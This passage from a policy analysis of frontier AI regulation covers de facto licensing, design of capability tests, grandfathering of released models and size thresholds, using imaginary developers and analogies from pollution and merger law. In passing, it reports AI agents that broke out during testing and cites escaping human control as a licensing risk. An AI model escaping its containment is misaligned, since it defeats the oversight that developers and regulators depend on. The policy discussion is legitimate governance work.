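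The signers have since agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, says that each company has until December 31 to set up its own team and appoint an outside auditor to check how safe its models are. The companies are also to announce by then how they will check that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

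Under the accord, companies run their own controls and choose their own auditors, so it relies on neither a fixed government test nor an official's approval. That makes the accord easy to join and hard to enforce. It also leaves the government's informal influence over releases unchanged.

### Was it licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Adam Conner argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step created one. Conner calls the framework voluntary "in name only" and argues that OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

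The White House is right about the law, because no statute required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI did wait, and said it did so at the government's request and against its own preference. That is what "de facto licensing" means, so the critics' term seems fair for the summer of 2026. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. If those requests came before the June 12 order, other developers had even more reason to treat the next request as a command.

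The evidence covers only two developers over a few weeks, and it doesn't show that every later release needed consent. It also doesn't show that the reviews were useless, since Anthropic fixed a weakness, which it described as minor, and CAISI got more time with a powerful model. A published procedure could have produced both results.

### How smaller developers fared

Both companies that officials restricted were incumbents, and none of these reports names a challenger that officials delayed or refused. Smaller developers and their allies complain mainly about what could happen. Semafor noted before the August briefing that companies outside it could face a complicated choice about whether to take part. In September a coalition of 28 groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, wrote to Trump that the secrecy put smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage.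 Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench their models, but it gives no example of a lab already disadvantaged this way.

The reported exemption for open models would spare some challengers from review, but not Elm, which sells access to a closed model and couldn't find out in advance whether its model counted as state of the art.

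The steps incumbents took to get their models released give a better idea of the burden. Anthropic dealt with two White House offices, the Treasury, Commerce and several national security agencies over ten weeks. Before Fable's launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips to search automatically for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $1.4 million, which even Alder could pay. But if reviewers have no written standard, they will naturally compare each applicant with the most careful company they have seen, and their expectations will rise whenever a rich company spends more.

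A sudden suspension would also hurt Elm far more than Anthropic, which could keep selling its older models throughout. At the $5.9 million a day worked out earlier, a 19-day suspension would cost Elm about $112 million, more than three-fifths of its expected surplus.

### Writing the criteria

A sensible law would make the published test the normal route to approval and give officials a narrow power to deal with dangers the test misses. A developer whose model passed would get permission automatically unless an official used that power.

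The authority should publish the skills it tests, the scoring method, the pass mark and some sample tasks, but keep the real tasks secret and draw them at random from a large pool. Any developer should be able to take a practice version of the test as often as it likes. If some tasks are classified, the authority can still publish the pass mark and describe the skills in general terms.

The test also has to be long enough. In the earlier example of risk classes, a model that solved more than 45% of the hacking tasks needed a full review, and Alder's solved 42%. If each review uses a fresh random set of tasks, luck matters a great deal in a short test:

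| | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model that can solve 42% of the pool scores above 45% | 24% of the time | 2.5% of the time |
| Model that can solve 50% of the pool scores 45% or less | 18% of the time | 0.1% of the time |

Letting developers retake the short test would make the second error more likely. With three attempts, the more dangerous model would pass 46% of the time. A longer test takes more computing time but greatly reduces both errors.

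The statute should list the dangers that can justify refusing a license, such as a model giving substantial help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or escaping human control. "Alignment" with US interests is far too broad a standard. The law should expressly exclude, as grounds for refusal, political views in a model's output, its developer's public statements and any dispute over government contracts. Officials who buy AI for the government should have no part in the review.

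Officials should also have to compare a model with what people can already use. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that could help. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find it

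By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on the first point, because weaker models could do the same work. A published scale would at least have given the two sides something specific to argue about. But large incumbents are drafting this one, so an agency shouldn't adopt it before smaller developers have had a chance to comment.

Suppose Alder's model passes the test, but a reviewer discovers a danger the test doesn't cover. When connected to common engineering software, the model can tamper with power-station controls. The reviewer should be able to hold the release for 30 days, renewable once, by describing the danger and the evidence in writing. The hold should lapse unless the authority publishes a draft test for that danger before the hold period ends. Alder would then know what to fix, and the next developer could check for the problem before filing. Each use of discretion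 would produce guidance of the kind that shortened device reviews.

The authority should give written reasons for every refusal, hold or condition, explaining what it found and what change would satisfy it. It should publish a version without the dangerous details, along with any general advice it gives a developer in private. Elm could then read what OpenAI's experts learned in Washington without sending its own experts there.

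**Appeal.** If a developer disputes a score, a second team needs to rerun the test, which should take about a week. Disputes about a hold should go to a judge with a short deadline, and the authority should have to justify the hold, since the model has already passed the published test. The judge can examine classified evidence in private, and a lawyer with security clearance can see it on the developer's behalf. The Center for American Progress also suggests letting Congress override a restriction, but that would probably do little for a challenger, which needs an answer within weeks and has little support in Congress.

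**Scheduled revision.** The authority should revise the tests every six months, on dates announced in advance. Large advances arrive about every 3.5 months, so one or two would fall between revisions. In the meantime, the authority could use its power to hold a release. OpenAI already does something similar to these revisions by adding newly discovered jailbreaks to its regular evaluations. The authority should drop tasks that no longer distinguish between models, and raise a pass mark when a capability has become freely available. The tests in force when a developer files should continue to apply to it, unless a hold has revealed a new danger in its model.

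These limits have to apply whichever law officials use. In June they relied on export controls, which Congress did not write to review AI models. If a licensing statute still allowed this, officials could send another letter to stop a model that had passed every published test.

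## Deciding what happens to models already released

When a new AI law takes effect, incumbents will already be selling models that have never gone through its procedures. A legislature can exempt those models permanently, give their developers a grace period, require a register entry without a review, or put every old model through the same process as a new one. What each option means in practice depends on the tier:

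| Option | Reporting duty | Registration | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | No reports on old models | Old models stay off the list | Old models stay on sale without a license |
| Grace period | Reports due later | Entries due later | Old models stay on sale but need a license by a set date |
| Registration without review | A short notice for each old model | An entry with basic facts | Old models stay on sale once listed |
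| Review of everything | A full report with test results | A full entry with test results | Every old model needs a license, and may have to come off sale until it gets one |

Exempting released models entirely benefits incumbents most, but it leaves the public exposed to any risks from those models, including ones nobody has looked for. A grace period limits how long that exposure lasts. Registration without review preserves incumbents' commercial advantage, but officials learn which models exist and can act on a dangerous one if they have the power to stop its use.

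Reviewing every released model removes the most risk and seems fairest to challengers, but it could delay them for months. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that about 18 models had passed 10^25 operations. An evaluator that handled two at a time and took 20 days on each would need 180 days for all 18. If Elm, the larger of the two imaginary challengers, had to wait behind them, it would get its answer on day 200, after spending more than half its cash.

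Whether to exempt models already released hardly affects competition under a reporting or registration duty, because the paperwork costs so little that exempting an incumbent gives it no noticeable advantage over a challenger. Under licensing, an exempt incumbent avoids both the cost of a full review and a 90-day wait that would eliminate Elm's expected profit.

### Old and new plants under the Clean Air Act

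American pollution law shows that old products can stay in use longer than expected when new ones face much stricter rules. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set federal emission standards for new power plants but not for existing ones. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a permit process that in effect required new coal plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from exhaust gases. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) reports that legislators expected the old plants to close after about 30 years. More than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018. A permit for a new boiler took an average of 496 days between 2002 and 2014.

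*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) explains why rules that are stricter for new plants keep old ones open. An owner runs a plant until maintaining it costs more than it earns. Suppose an old power plant earns $10 million a year and maintenance costs $6 million, rising by $1 million each year. It will close in four years. If strict rules discourage new plants, electricity becomes scarcer and the old plant might earn $12 million a year, so it stays open for six years. Because old plants are usually dirtier, a stricter standard for new ones can even increase pollution for a while.

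There are reasonable arguments for grandfathering. Stavins notes that it is often cheaper to build pollution controls into a new plant than to add them to an old one, and that it seems fair not to change the rules for people who have already invested. But grandfathering also appeals to existing firms, which profit from rules that make entry expensive, and to politicians, who find it easier to impose costs on factories that don't exist yet.

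*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the boiler study, compares exempt boilers with those subject to New Source Review, accounting for state pollution rules. The exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a fall from about 4% to 1.6%. Exempt boilers also ran about 1,150 more hours a year. The researchers estimate that the extra sulfur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion in damage a year. That figure is much less certain than the effect on retirements, since the 2022 working paper put the damage at $65 billion for 1998 alone.

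Grandfathering can also discourage owners from improving what they have. An old plant lost its exemption if its owner made a "major modification" rather than doing routine maintenance, but there was no agreed way to tell the two apart. In 1999 the Justice Department sued seven utilities and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, in some cases over work done 15 to 20 years earlier.

*The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, a preliminary draft by Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), studies the effects of this tougher enforcement by comparing coal plants that risked having to install scrubbers with plants that already had them, and so had much less to lose. The published version, *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (2012), finds that tougher enforcement reduced capital investment at the vulnerable plants but had no discernible effect on their emissions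 or other inputs.

The rule could block useful changes. In 2000, for example, Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a design that would make two generating units more reliable and fuel-efficient. A regional Environmental Protection Agency official ruled that this was a major modification. To avoid a costly retrofit, the company agreed not to run the plant harder than before.

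### AI models age much faster than boilers

An incumbent AI developer could reply that nobody will still be using today's language models in 40 years. Stavins finds that rules favoring old products do more harm when the products last longer. New-car emission standards, for instance, discouraged people from replacing their old cars. Stavins cites an estimate that the 1981 standards raised carbon monoxide emissions by about 1% over the first four years, but that within six years emissions were lower than they would have been without the standards.

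Most leading AI models fall behind within months, so exempting one already on sale can't protect an incumbent for long. The cost of adding controls to existing products is also a weaker reason for exempting hosted models than for exempting power plants, since Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 in about two weeks.

The argument for exempting released models is good as long as the exemption covers only the version on sale when the law takes effect. If every update is also exempt, an incumbent can keep improving the same model for years without a review. It would also have a reason to build on old models when it would otherwise start again with a safer design. The law's definition of a new model therefore matters more than the exemption.

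### The EU's grace period

Article 111 of the EU AI Act gives developers until August 2, 2027 to bring general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance. Later models had to comply from the start, although the *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* note that the European Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026.

The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law left the 2027 deadline for general-purpose models unchanged, but gave older systems that generate text, images, audio or video until December 2, 2026, to start marking their output as artificial. The rules in Article 111 are looser for AI systems for high-risk uses. Those already on the market when their rules start to apply are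 exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are for public authorities.

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that a developer doesn't have to retrain an old general-purpose model, or make it unlearn data, if this isn't feasible. If information about the model is missing, the developer must disclose the gap and justify it.

Two years is longer than most leading models stay competitive, so many developers will never have to bring their old versions into compliance. The extra time may help developers more with updated models. In *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025), Clifford Chance interprets the Commission's guidelines as treating everything the original developer does after a model's large pre-training run as part of the same model. This supports an argument that updated models keep the 2027 deadline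 until the developer does another large pre-training run.

A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties for the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* says that such a company must comply immediately, even if the original model is still in its grace period.

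Suppose an incumbent published the weights of a model in early 2025 after training it with 6 × 10^25 operations. If it uses another 3 × 10^25 operations to improve the model, it can argue that it has until August 2027 to comply. If Elm downloads the weights and does the same work, it must comply at once because it has used half the original compute. Clifford Chance notes that earlier drafts applied the one-third test to both companies. That was fairer, and it is hard to see a safety reason for the change.

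The damage to competition is probably small, because the AI Act requires documentation and risk management but not prior approval. The guidelines also don't bind courts, so a court could reject the incumbent's argument. Under a licensing law, the same definition would let one company launch immediately while the other waited for permission.

### What counts as a substantial modification

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, has no general exemption for old models. Its registration duty covers operating a model as well as building one, so a large developer must register even if it releases nothing new. A large developer's safety framework must also cover all of its frontier models. But a developer must produce a transparency report only when it deploys a new model or one with a "substantial modification".

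The bill defines that as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, one that makes a catastrophic risk assessment necessary. Its examples are releasing weights, adding a feature and letting users fine-tune the model in a new way. These are sensible triggers, because each can make a model more dangerous without further training.

The definition is weaker on further training. If an incumbent trained its model for another month, greatly improved the model's hacking ability, and offered it through the same interface at the same price, the model would be more dangerous, but the developer would arguably not have changed how it deploys it. Officials might call the result a new model, a term the bill leaves undefined. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications, which could settle the point, but a regulation can't easily broaden a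 definition that Congress has limited to deployment.

A better test would be a set margin on published tests of dangerous capabilities, as suggested earlier for licensed models. The comparison should always be with the version on sale when the law took effect, so that small updates can't add up to a large change without exceeding the margin. A compute test could back this up for dangers that the capability tests miss, provided the law adds up the compute used in successive updates, so that four updates that each used 10% of the original compute would count as 40%.

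The test should also avoid the Detroit Edison problem. If retraining an old model to refuse more questions about weapons ended its exemption, the developer might not retrain it. The law should say that patches and stronger safeguards never count as substantial modifications. To prevent abuse, the developer should have to rerun the tests and show that the patched model isn't more capable in any dangerous area.

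These definitions need to be in place from the start. The National Research Council's *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution* (2006) described the scope of routine maintenance as still "in considerable dispute" almost 30 years after Congress created the program.

### One incumbent and one challenger

Suppose a licensing law with a 90-day review takes effect on March 1, 2028. Cedar, the imaginary incumbent, released its current model on December 1, 2027, and expects to sell it until September 1. Its next model will be ready on June 1. Elm finishes its first model on March 1 and applies that day, so it can launch on May 30 if there is no queue.

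| Rule for old models | Cedar's current model | Cedar's next model |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for the existing version | On sale throughout | On sale August 30, after review |
| Exemption that updates inherit | On sale throughout | On sale June 1, if it counts as an update |
| Six-month grace period | On sale until September 1 without a license | On sale August 30, after review |
| Registration without review | On sale throughout, once listed | On sale August 30, after review |
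| Review of everything before further sales | Off sale from March 1 to May 30 | On sale August 30, after review |

If the exemption covers only the existing version, Elm launches on May 30 and competes with Cedar's six-month-old model until August 30. If updates inherit the exemption, Cedar's next model arrives two days after Elm's. By the earlier estimates, a 90-day wait would cost Elm $360 million if rivals' new models wait too and $504 million if they don't, so letting updates inherit the exemption would cost Elm roughly another $144 million.

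The six-month grace period would end on the day Cedar already planned to retire its current model, so Cedar could withdraw the model without ever applying for a license. A licensing requirement has little effect on an old model if the grace period is at least as long as the model's remaining commercial life. A legislature that wants officials to examine old models should therefore allow about 90 days.

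Taking Cedar's model off sale in March would treat the two companies alike, but it would cut off Cedar's customers for three months over a model that nobody has found to be dangerous. A better rule would make Cedar register the model by March 1 and submit it to the same tests as Elm's while sales continue. Officials could use their stop power if Cedar's model turned out to be dangerous. They should review Elm's application before the models already on sale, because Cedar loses nothing by waiting.

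If the legislature decides not to review old models, it can still reduce Cedar's advantage. It could let Elm launch on March 1 if Elm's model has safeguards comparable to those of an exempt model still on sale and scores no higher on the published tests. This permission should end when the exempt model leaves the market. Otherwise, unreviewed models could set the standard for newcomers for decades, as unreviewed products did under the 1976 device law.

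If Cedar knew that models released by a February 29 cut-off would be exempt, it might rush one out that month with less testing. The AI Act gave developers a year's notice of its August 2025 cut-off. To avoid this risk, a licensing law could exempt only models that were on sale when legislators introduced the bill.

### Models with published weights

If Cedar had published its model's weights in December, refusing Cedar a license in May would stop it from hosting the model or distributing more copies, but other people could keep running the copies they already had.

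Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would extend somewhat further. By default, an order would also apply to versions made by fine-tuning the model or merging it with another, and to later models trained largely on the model's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone who had already downloaded the weights and acts independently of them appears not to be bound.

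Officials should still test old models with published weights, because hospitals, banks and software companies could use the results to prepare for likely attacks. Officials could also use them to see which capabilities are already freely available, so that they don't refuse to approve a challenger's model for having the same ones.

Officials can still restrict an exempt model that has only ever run on its developer's machines. If the developer decides to publish the weights, it should lose the exemption and have to complete a review before releasing them.

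## Exempting smaller developers

Size carve-outs exempt developers below a set level of revenue, spending or training compute, or give them lighter duties. They help challengers, whereas exempting models already on sale mostly helps incumbents. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes a cosponsor, Scott Franklin, who wants smaller innovators to spend their time building new technologies instead of navigating red tape. But a small company can build a dangerous model, and the duties it would face depend a good deal on which measure of size the rules use.

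### Four measures of size

Training compute gives some information about a model but little about whether its developer can afford to comply, so most frontier laws combine it with a financial measure.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, used training cost to exempt smaller developers. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and would have required their developers to have safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid catastrophes. Critics objected that cheaper computing would push more and more developers over a fixed compute threshold, so legislators added a second condition, that the computing for a model cost at least $100 million (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). Alder's run, at about $176 million, would have met both conditions. But if computing prices halved, the same run would cost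 $88 million and be exempt, even though the model would be just as capable.

California, New York and Illinois impose their heavier duties only on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Wilson Sonsini notes that Connecticut uses the same figures in its new whistleblower law. Revenue is easy to check and shows which developers can afford the heavier duties, but it is a poor guide to risk. A company that gives its model away may have millions of users and hardly any revenue, and a company still training its first model usually has no revenue.

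A threshold based on development spending can cover a company before it sells anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. Spending is harder to audit than revenue, because someone has to decide which chips and salaries count. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, counts spending on security and evaluation, so a developer that spends more on safety moves closer to the threshold for the heavier duties.

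### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The bill combines compute, revenue and spending:

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new or substantially modified model; incident reports within 72 hours; emergency orders can apply |
| Large | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Published safety framework; yearly outside audit; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; registration and a fee |
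| Very large | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

Each tier keeps the duties of the tiers below it. Developers recalculate their totals, including their affiliates, on the first day of every month. All revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to AI.

Established developers can easily reach the top tier. Anthropic's revenue, for example, averaged more than $5 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026.

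A verification organization is a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to judge very large developers. The yearly audit checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, while the verification organization judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. To get a license, an organization must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan with its tests and methods.

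The verifier reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If Cedar, the imaginary incumbent, received a report on March 1, it would have until March 15 to describe its response. The verifier would then have a week to give an opinion on that response, and Cedar would have to send the government the opinion and a summary of the findings by March 31. The department can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident. The bill leaves the question of when corrective action is compulsory to regulations.

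This design avoids a weakness of the Illinois audit, in which the state may see only what the developer chooses not to redact. It also gives verifiers a reason to be strict, since they lose their license if a model they approved turns out to fall short of the standard and they had not warned of the problem. But the bill protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove willful misconduct, so the threat of losing the license has to be their main reason to be strict. The department would therefore need enough licensed verifiers to do without a bad one. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether a market with enough verifiers was developing.

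The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that an earlier draft of the bill, from June, would have applied even the basic duties only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue, so a lab with no sales would not have had to report an escaped model. The July bill removed that threshold. It also limited the verification duty to the very largest developers, where the draft had placed it on all large ones.

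Officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. They would review the thresholds every two years and could take account of better algorithms and cheaper hardware. But if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with 5 × 10^25 operations, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

In late August, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act was still pressing for a committee vote and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

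### Three developers under the rules

Suppose three companies have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million. Over the past 36 months, Cedar has earned $8 billion, half of it last year, and spent $12 billion on AI. Elm, the larger of the two challengers, has earned nothing and spent $3 billion, including $1.2 billion last year. The third company, Hazel, publishes its models' weights. It has earned $30 million from support contracts and spent $400 million.

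| Rule | Cedar | Elm | Hazel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| State laws with a $500 million revenue line | Full duties | Lighter duties | Lighter duties |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large | Lowest tier | Lowest tier |

Elm has spent three times the threshold for the "large" tier, but it stays in the lowest tier because a developer must also meet a revenue test and Elm has no revenue. It therefore needs no safety framework, audit or registration while it trains and tests its model. If Elm's agents broke out during testing, as OpenAI's did, Elm would have to report the incident within 72 hours, but the bill would not have required it to plan for one.

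A transparency report must list the catastrophic-risk assessments that the developer conducted under its framework. Elm has no framework, so its report could apparently give the model's release date, languages and intended uses but leave the risk section empty.

The gap closes soon after Elm starts selling. By the earlier estimates, Elm would earn $50 million in about ten days. If it launched on June 1, it would become a large developer on July 1 and have 90 days, until September 29, to meet the extra duties. By then its model would be almost halfway through its nine-month commercial life. A lab that used its model only internally might never become a large developer.

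Congress could fix this by dropping the revenue test from the "large" tier. Suppose a framework, an audit and registration cost Elm $5 million a year. Elm would lose more than that from one day's delay, so the exemption does very little to help it compete. Congress could also replace "and" with "or", but then a company with $60 million in revenue and a modest AI budget would have the same duties as one that had spent billions.

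Hazel fails both tests, as the sponsors presumably intended. An emergency order can reach developers of every size, but it would probably come too late for Hazel's model, because nobody can recall the weights after release. Hazel's revenue is therefore a poor reason to examine the model less closely before release.

The rule on affiliates matters too, because Elm might belong to a rich parent company whose revenue would put Elm in a higher tier. The bill defines an affiliate only in terms of control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, might exclude a parent that owns Elm directly. This is probably a drafting error, but the parent's lawyers could use it to argue that its revenue doesn't count.

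### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and make the developer, rather than the model, the main target of regulation. They compare frontier AI with banking, where products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drugmaker's carelessness, by contrast, doesn't usually make pills that have already left the factory more dangerous.

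They argue partly that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. Soon after the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by using more compute when responding to a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. Training compute is also getting harder to count. A law would have to specify whether the total includes failed runs, compute used to generate synthetic training data, and compute used to run an earlier model that helped design the new one.

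Some risks also don't come from any single model. A thief might steal an important algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor a lab's models. Two models could also be more dangerous together than either is alone, for example if one is a skilled autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker one has that knowledge but can't act on it. A rule about the developer can cover its security, its staff and the way it combines its models.

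This approach also avoids much of the difficulty of deciding what counts as a new model. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on any new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and report major decisions in between, whether they involved what it called a new model or an update. This works well for disclosure, but under licensing, officials would still need to know which version they had approved.

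A developer could split its spending among several companies to keep each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers, an attempt to evade the rule would be easy to notice.

Evasion can be subtler than that, as merger control shows. HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026) describes a deal in which Nvidia licensed the chipmaker Groq's technology and agreed to hire its key employees instead of buying the company. The two apparently did not notify the antitrust agencies. Two senators suggested in March that Nvidia may have broken the rule against structuring a deal to avoid notification. An AI law could apply a similar rule to developers that move staff or models to a friendly but legally separate company.

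A more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, which many small developers could build. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer. They argue that the leading companies would still need rules of their own, because their models would pose distinctive risks, and that governments should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

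They also discuss hybrids, in which a developer comes under the law because of a model's compute and the duties then cover the whole company. They think this could be a sensible intermediate step. The FRONTIER Act is partly a hybrid, but the safety framework it requires has to cover only models above 10^26 operations. If Cedar built a model like o1-mini, it could leave that model out of its framework. Extending the framework to all of a covered developer's general-purpose models would fix this without bringing any small companies under the law.

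### Firms that stop growing

A company near a threshold may limit its growth to stay below it. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labor rules start at 50 employees. At that size a firm must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its workers and report every month on its employment contracts. Firing ten or more people at once also becomes much more expensive.

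*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records covering French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a bulge of firms with just under 50 workers and a sharp drop at 50. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had 49 again the next year, compared with 4% of those with 47. Firms just below the threshold were also unusually productive for their size, which suggests that some good firms held back from growing.

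The researchers estimate that the rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labor. The extra cost at the 50th employee was only about a fifth of one average wage, and it rose from there. That was still enough to make it better for a firm that would otherwise have had between 50 and about 59 workers to stop at 49. They put the loss to the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These totals depend on their model of the economy and are much less certain than the bulge of firms at 49 workers. Small firms gained because they paid lower wages without bearing the cost of the rules.

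The same reasoning shows how far an AI developer might hold back its revenue. If crossing the states' $500 million revenue threshold costs $10 million a year, and each extra dollar of revenue brings 20 cents of profit, a developer would need another $50 million in revenue to cover the cost. One that could earn between $500 million and $550 million would therefore do better to stay at $500 million. A company growing 47% a quarter, as Anthropic recently did, would pass through this narrow range in about three weeks.

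The range is much wider if crossing the threshold means a licensing review. If each year's review cost a developer $177 million, as a 30-day wait would cost Elm, the developer would need to expect nearly $1.4 billion in revenue for crossing to be worthwhile. A challenger might instead sell itself to an incumbent or stay small, the opposite of what the exemption was meant to achieve.

Compute thresholds are probably easier to avoid than revenue thresholds. A developer can stay under a compute threshold by ending a training run early, as Alder could, but few companies turn away customers to keep their revenue low.

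### Harms below the line

A threshold also affects what officials know about. In 2001 Congress raised the deal size above which American companies had to notify the government of a merger from $10 million to $50 million. Smaller mergers could still be illegal, but antitrust agencies no longer heard about them automatically.

*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compared mergers that became exempt from filing with larger ones that still needed to file. Investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, and the number of those mergers that were between competitors rose sharply. Companies had apparently been avoiding such deals because they expected officials to investigate. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) reports that the exemption concentrated over $50 billion of US output in the following ten years.

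Those results don't show that the extra mergers did harm. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, notes that the study identified competitors by broad industry codes, which often cover far more than a real market. Some of the deals may have been beneficial, and Wollmann agreed that the findings could not show where the threshold should be.

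Wollmann's later paper, *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers part of this criticism. It examines about 4,000 changes of ownership among American dialysis clinics between 1996 and 2017, only half of which the companies had to report. The exemption made enforcement about 90% less likely. After exempt deals that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell by two percentage points from 86%, and their hospitalization rate rose by four points from 64%. Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every deal would have brought about $2.1 billion in benefits at an agency cost of $10 million. This estimate excludes the companies' costs, which Wollmann thinks a simpler form for small deals could keep low.

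Small deals in dialysis can be harmful because buying one clinic can eliminate all the competition in a town. Small frontier AI developers can also pose risks, because a model's ability to help with a cyberattack doesn't depend on how many customers its developer has. If these developers don't have to report, officials may not learn which of their models are dangerous until someone misuses one.

The merger studies therefore support keeping the least burdensome duties for every developer above the compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act does this for transparency and incident reports but not for registration. Elm and Hazel should register too, since the form takes little work, and Congress could waive their fee.

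### Softening the step

Legislators have several ways to make a threshold less abrupt, and each suits a different kind of duty.

**Phase-in periods** give a growing company time to prepare. The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois audit rule both allow 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large. That is probably enough time for Elm to write a safety framework, but the FRONTIER Act also requires it to hire an auditor by then, when there would be almost nothing to audit. Allowing a year for the first audit would make more sense. A phase-in doesn't help a company that wants to stay below the size threshold permanently. It would also be a bad way to soften licensing, because Elm's riskiest model could be on sale before the phase-in ended.

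**Sliding duties** increase with a company's size. If France had charged its 2.3% only on the wages of the 50th worker and later ones, there would have been no jump at 50 workers. A fee for AI developers could similarly be set at 0.1% of annual revenue above $50 million, so that a company earning $51 million would pay $1,000 and one earning $5 billion would pay $4.95 million. Audits can also become more frequent with size, from every third year for a small developer to every year for a large one. But requirements to have a safety framework or to test a model before release can't be scaled this way, because each has to be met in full.

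**Capability triggers** apply heavier duties when a model shows a dangerous skill, regardless of the developer's size. They fit the purpose of frontier regulation best, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that they would reward developers for not testing for such skills, and that experts still disagree about which skills are dangerous and how to measure them. A law could address the first problem by requiring every developer above the compute threshold to run the same published tests. The second problem is harder to solve, which is a good reason to keep the basic duties in place whatever a model scores.

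Under that arrangement, Hazel would be exempt from the expensive audits because its revenue is low, but its model would still have to be tested. If the model scored no higher than models whose weights anyone can already download, Hazel could publish the weights after filing a report. If the model was much better at hacking than those models, Hazel would need the same review as Cedar before releasing the weights. A full review might cost $30 million, as much as Hazel has earned in three years, so the government might have to pay for some of it or help Hazel with the testing in a regulatory sandbox.

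## Regulatory sandboxes for startups

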